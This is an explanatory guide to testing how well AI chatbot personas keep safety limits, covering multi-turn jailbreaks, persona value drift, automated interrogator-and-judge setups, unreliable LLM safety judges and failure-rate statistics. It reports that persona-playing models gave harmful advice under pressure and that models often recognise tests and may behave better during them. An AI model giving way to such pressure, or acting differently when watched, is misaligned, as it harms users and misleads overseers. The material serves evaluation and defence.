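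Testers should try every case both as a first message and late in a conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used recorded conversations, which are easy to run, but a recorded user can't react to the character, so some conversations should be live, with another model playing the user. *MUSE* (2026) ran several multi-turn attacks on six models. The models first complied fully after 3.8 to 7 turns on average, depending on the model and the attack. Those averages include only the attacks that eventually succeeded, so a conversation isn't necessarily safe after turn seven.

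The number of replies to score grows quickly with each added condition. Twenty test cases and their twins, run on four personas at two lengths, with no pressure and under each of six kinds of pressure, produce 11,200 replies if each combination is run five times.

### Keep the scores apart

Each run should produce at least three scores: the share of forbidden requests on which the model kept its limit, the share of harmless twins it refused, and persona fidelity. Suppose one version of Captain Marr refuses 95 of 100 forbidden requests and 40 of 100 harmless twins, while another refuses 85 forbidden requests and 5 twins. If the tester averages the share of correct responses on the two sets, the second version scores 90% and the first 77.5%, although the second gives three times as many harmful answers. An operator might reasonably choose the second version for some limits, but not for the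 one on explosives.

Refusals can also be partial or indirect. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) separates full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and *MUSE* also separates direct refusals from indirect ones, which are common in role-play. *MUSE* reports a strict failure rate that counts only full compliance and a lenient one that adds partial compliance. Publishing both rates shows readers how much the failure rate depends on partial compliance.

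Exit rules need a score of their own, since a fidelity score can penalise a correct exit.

### Claiming to be Voldemort

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a test that separates how fully a model takes on a character from how much the character changes the model's values. It has 30 items, each with a prompt and a rubric, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. The main results are two scores from 0 to 1.

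The score for depth combines five measures, such as whether the model introduces itself as the character and whether it stays in the role when the tester tells it to step out. The score for value drift combines six measures. Five cover refusals of harmful requests and answers to moral questions, so the score rises when a persona makes the model more harmful, not merely different. The sixth is whether the character claims knowledge it couldn't have, for example when Voldemort claims to have mastered the programming language Python.

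The researchers turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort in several ways, including these four.

| Method | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that a special tag switches on | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. But when the researchers asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused in the Assistant's ordinary voice, and the other three gave advice. How a model identifies itself is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. The tagged version gave advice even though its drift score was as low as that of the version that refused, so a low average does not rule out individual failures.

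The system prompt produced at least as much depth as ordinary fine-tuning for both Voldemort and Stalin. Maiya and colleagues found that trained personas held up better than prompted ones, but they used much smaller models and a different training method, and they tested the personas with direct instructions to stop role-playing. Larger models may follow system prompts better.

Models also differed widely in depth under a system prompt, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 0.35 and Llama 3.3 70B scoring 0.96. Claude rarely refused to answer questions about its identity, but it often answered as the Assistant. A low score can be good or bad for an operator, because Personascope gives a model credit for staying in character even when it is asked what it really is. An operator who reuses the identity questions should score them separately from the character's style and knowledge.

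### Small changes in wording

Several early Personascope findings disappeared when Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones. On one item, which asks a fine-tuned model to step out of character, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.00. Scores on two other items fell from 0.94 to 0.55 and from 0.95 to 0.45. The researchers now base their main scores on the open versions. Anyone writing a persona test should try several wordings of each question before trusting a result.

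The wording of the persona prompt also affects how much a model's values drift. A system prompt that gave GPT-4.1 only Voldemort's name produced a depth of 0.85 but a value drift of 0.18. The original prompt, which also told the model to answer every question in character, produced a drift of 0.64, and three other prompts with a similar instruction produced drifts between 0.56 and 0.66. These results come from one model and one villain, but they fit the argument about loyalty to the role that Qin and colleagues found in reasoning traces. An operator can easily run the same tests with and without the instruction to stay in character.

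Personascope also includes a nine-turn conversation with a harmful request at turn 3 and another at turn 9. In one example, a model playing Voldemort refuses to help with dangerous chemistry at turn 3, then gives advice on suppressing the press at turn 9. Berczi and colleagues present this as a limit gradually eroding, but the model may have been less likely to refuse the second request at any turn. A cleaner test would make the same request at turn 3 in one copy of the conversation and at turn 9 in another.

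### An interrogator, a target and a judge

Shouqi and colleagues automated the whole process in August 2026. One model, the interrogator, puts pressure on the target model and adapts to its replies. The target plays the persona for ten turns, and then a judging program scores the conversation.

The table gives the overall robustness scores for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 is best. In the baseline, the interrogator only tried to override the role.

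| Persona | One strategy | Mixed strategies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare assistant | 0.837 | 0.634 | 0.203 |
| Customer support agent | 0.867 | 0.693 | 0.174 |
| Financial adviser | 0.850 | 0.661 | 0.189 |

The overall score understates the result because it combines rule violations with role fidelity, drift and consistency. The healthcare assistant's detected violations rose from about two per ten-turn conversation to nearly six, based on working backwards from the published formula.

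It is less clear that mixing strategies caused the drop. The baseline used one of the easier strategies and the mixed condition added harder ones, so a single hard strategy might have caused as large a drop. Difficulty may also explain why violations were rare in the first three turns and much more common after the sixth, since the interrogator favoured easy strategies early on. Applying each strategy at every stage would separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty.

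The scoring is also crude, because it relies largely on keywords. It counts the phrase "you have" as one sign that the healthcare assistant has made a diagnosis, but the phrase also occurs in "Do you have someone who can drive you to hospital?" In a check of 60 turns, the automatic scores correlated well with three experts' scores (0.75 to 0.82) but understated violations by 0.08 on average.

The study also tests only three personas, all of them service workers. None is a companion, a villain or a character in a story, so it provides little evidence about Captain Marr. The researchers tested two other models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, only as the healthcare assistant. Both were more robust than Llama, scoring 0.681 and 0.712. Claims of authority and emotional manipulation caused the most violations in all three models, so they are sensible strategies to test first. The paper is inconsistent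 about how many strategies each persona faced. Its results refer to all six, but its description of the personas lists only three or four for each.

### When a model notices the test

Anthropic uses the same three-part design in Petri, an open-source tool that has been part of its safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses the problem that models can often recognise an automated test and may behave better during it. For example, a simulated user who reveals an implausible secret in every message could make a character app look safer than it is.

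Anthropic added a classifier that has the interrogator rewrite unrealistic messages, and revised its scenarios, for instance by adding specific names and places. Together these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. The work targeted suspicion that models state openly, so unstated suspicion may have fallen less.

As a side effect of realism, some models took fewer surprising actions, apparently because the opportunities for misconduct had become so subtle that the models missed them. Testers should therefore read some transcripts before treating a lower failure rate as an improvement. They should also use more than one model to run the test, as Anthropic did with two interrogators and three judges.

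In a later version, Anthropic added an option to test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use. The company also handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

### Can a model judge role-play?

Most testers will need LLM judges to score thousands of replies. These judges can come close to human raters on persona fidelity. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two people, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a judge agreed closely with people on how well a reply embodied its persona, but poorly on whether the model had kept its earlier commitments. People also disagreed with each other about commitments because some were stricter about what counts as keeping one, so the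 solution is a clearer rule rather than a better judge.

Asking judges narrow questions also helps. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) compared one overall verdict on fidelity with separate judgments of how a reply handles the task, the stance it takes and its style. On a hard set of personalities, a Llama judge scored 0.04 on a strict accuracy measure with the overall verdict and between 0.55 and 0.61 with the separate judgments.

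*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that judges understand characters at all. The researchers showed models short dialogues, mostly from novels, and asked which of several characters was speaking. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary dialogue, because the researchers kept only cases that another strong model had found difficult. Judges have also improved since 2025. Models trained to reason did better, but extra training on role-play did not help.

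### Why harm is harder to judge

A story can mislead the judge as well as the model under test. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a model rewrote replies in a storytelling style, which is also the style of nearly every reply in a character app. People gave the rewritten replies the same labels as the originals, but three of the four safety judges missed more of the harmful ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

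Jailbreaks cause automatic judges to make further errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to harmful requests, most of them disguised by an attack, and found that the judges did little better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had already called harmful. The four judges would score much better on a full test, which includes many plain refusals. A panel of judges is not a reliable solution, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

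LLM judges can also ignore the rule they are supposed to apply. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of what is unsafe. The judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. An operator who allows fictional violence may therefore get scores based on a different policy. When the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the same messages into categories 1 and 2, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. An operator can also test a judge by running it without the written rule. If its verdicts stay the same on cases where the rule should matter, it is probably not using the rule.

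### When a harmful reply counts as a success

Many judges count any alarming reply as a successful jailbreak, even if it would be useless to someone with bad intentions. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted replies into five groups: refusals, irrelevant answers, answers too vague to help, incorrect answers and real successes. It tested five jailbreaks on four older models with 200 harmful requests, and five graduate students decided by majority vote which attacks had worked.

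| Who or what decided | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.1% |
| A widely used GPT-4 judge | 38.6% |
| The new judge without a reference answer | 18.5% |
| The new judge with a reference answer | 9.7% |

The GPT-4 judge overstated success by about 27 percentage points. Finer categories, a newer judge model or both produced most of the improvement, before the researchers added the reference, a list of what a useful answer would have to contain. The reference removed most of the remaining error and left the judge slightly too lenient. An operator can get some of this benefit without writing out dangerous information. For Captain Marr, the rubric could be that a reply fails if it gives ingredients with quantities and passes if it only describes the blast.

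Tests differ in how they score an incorrect recipe. Liu and colleagues count it as a failed attack, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels it harmful because the model tried to comply. The stricter label seems better for a persona limit, since a faulty explosive could hurt the user, and a model that tries to help may get the recipe right next time. That label would not apply to a villain who only boasts, because the model hasn't tried to provide a recipe.

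Partial answers are a common source of disagreement. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people reviewed 240 replies, which the researchers had chosen partly because automatic judges disagreed about them. The reviewers called 108 ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times.

A tester can correct for a judge's errors by having people check random samples of its verdicts. Suppose a judge flags 400 of 1,000 replies as harmful, and people check 100 of the flagged replies and agree on 60. This suggests that about 240 of the 400 are harmful, so the estimated harm rate falls from 40% to 24%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends this correction, but the correction leaves out harm that the judge missed. If people also check 100 of the 600 replies the judge passed and find 5 harmful, that adds about 30 harmful replies and raises the estimate to 27%.

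### What zero failures can prove

Suppose Captain Marr keeps a limit in all 300 trials. Her true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely will often get through 300 trials by luck. The chance of that is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures in every million similar requests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

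The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the judge catches every failure. Ten runs of the same 30 prompts are not 300 independent trials, because prompts that nobody thought of remain untested. If the judge misses 30% of failures, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

Small tests prove even less. Personascope used eight samples for most of its items, and eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, when a test finds no failures, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero.

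### From one turn to a hundred

A failure rate that looks small for one reply can be large for a whole conversation. If Captain Marr has a 0.5% chance of breaking a limit on each turn, the chance that she does so at least once in 100 turns is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

This assumes that every turn carries the same risk and that turns are independent. Neither is likely in role-play. If the risk doubles to 1% after the fiftieth turn, perhaps because the user has built up pressure, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 53%. A test that stopped at turn ten would not detect this increase in risk.

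Risk can cluster in a few conversations. Suppose each conversation lasts about 100 turns, 95% of users never ask for anything forbidden, and the other 5% push so hard that each turn has a 10% chance of failure. The average failure rate is 0.5% per turn, but only about 5% of conversations contain a failure, and those contain about ten each.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow each request to have its own failure probability. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is then:

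1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Researchers found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to produce an unwanted response. They measured how the highest probabilities grew within a small test and used this to estimate the risk from the worst request in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones, and the researchers mostly applied it to single requests.

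A persona tester can use the same idea on a smaller scale by repeating requests. If a request gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, while 30 runs will reveal it about 96% of the time. Repeats are most useful for the riskiest cases, such as a rogue under emotional pressure late in a conversation.
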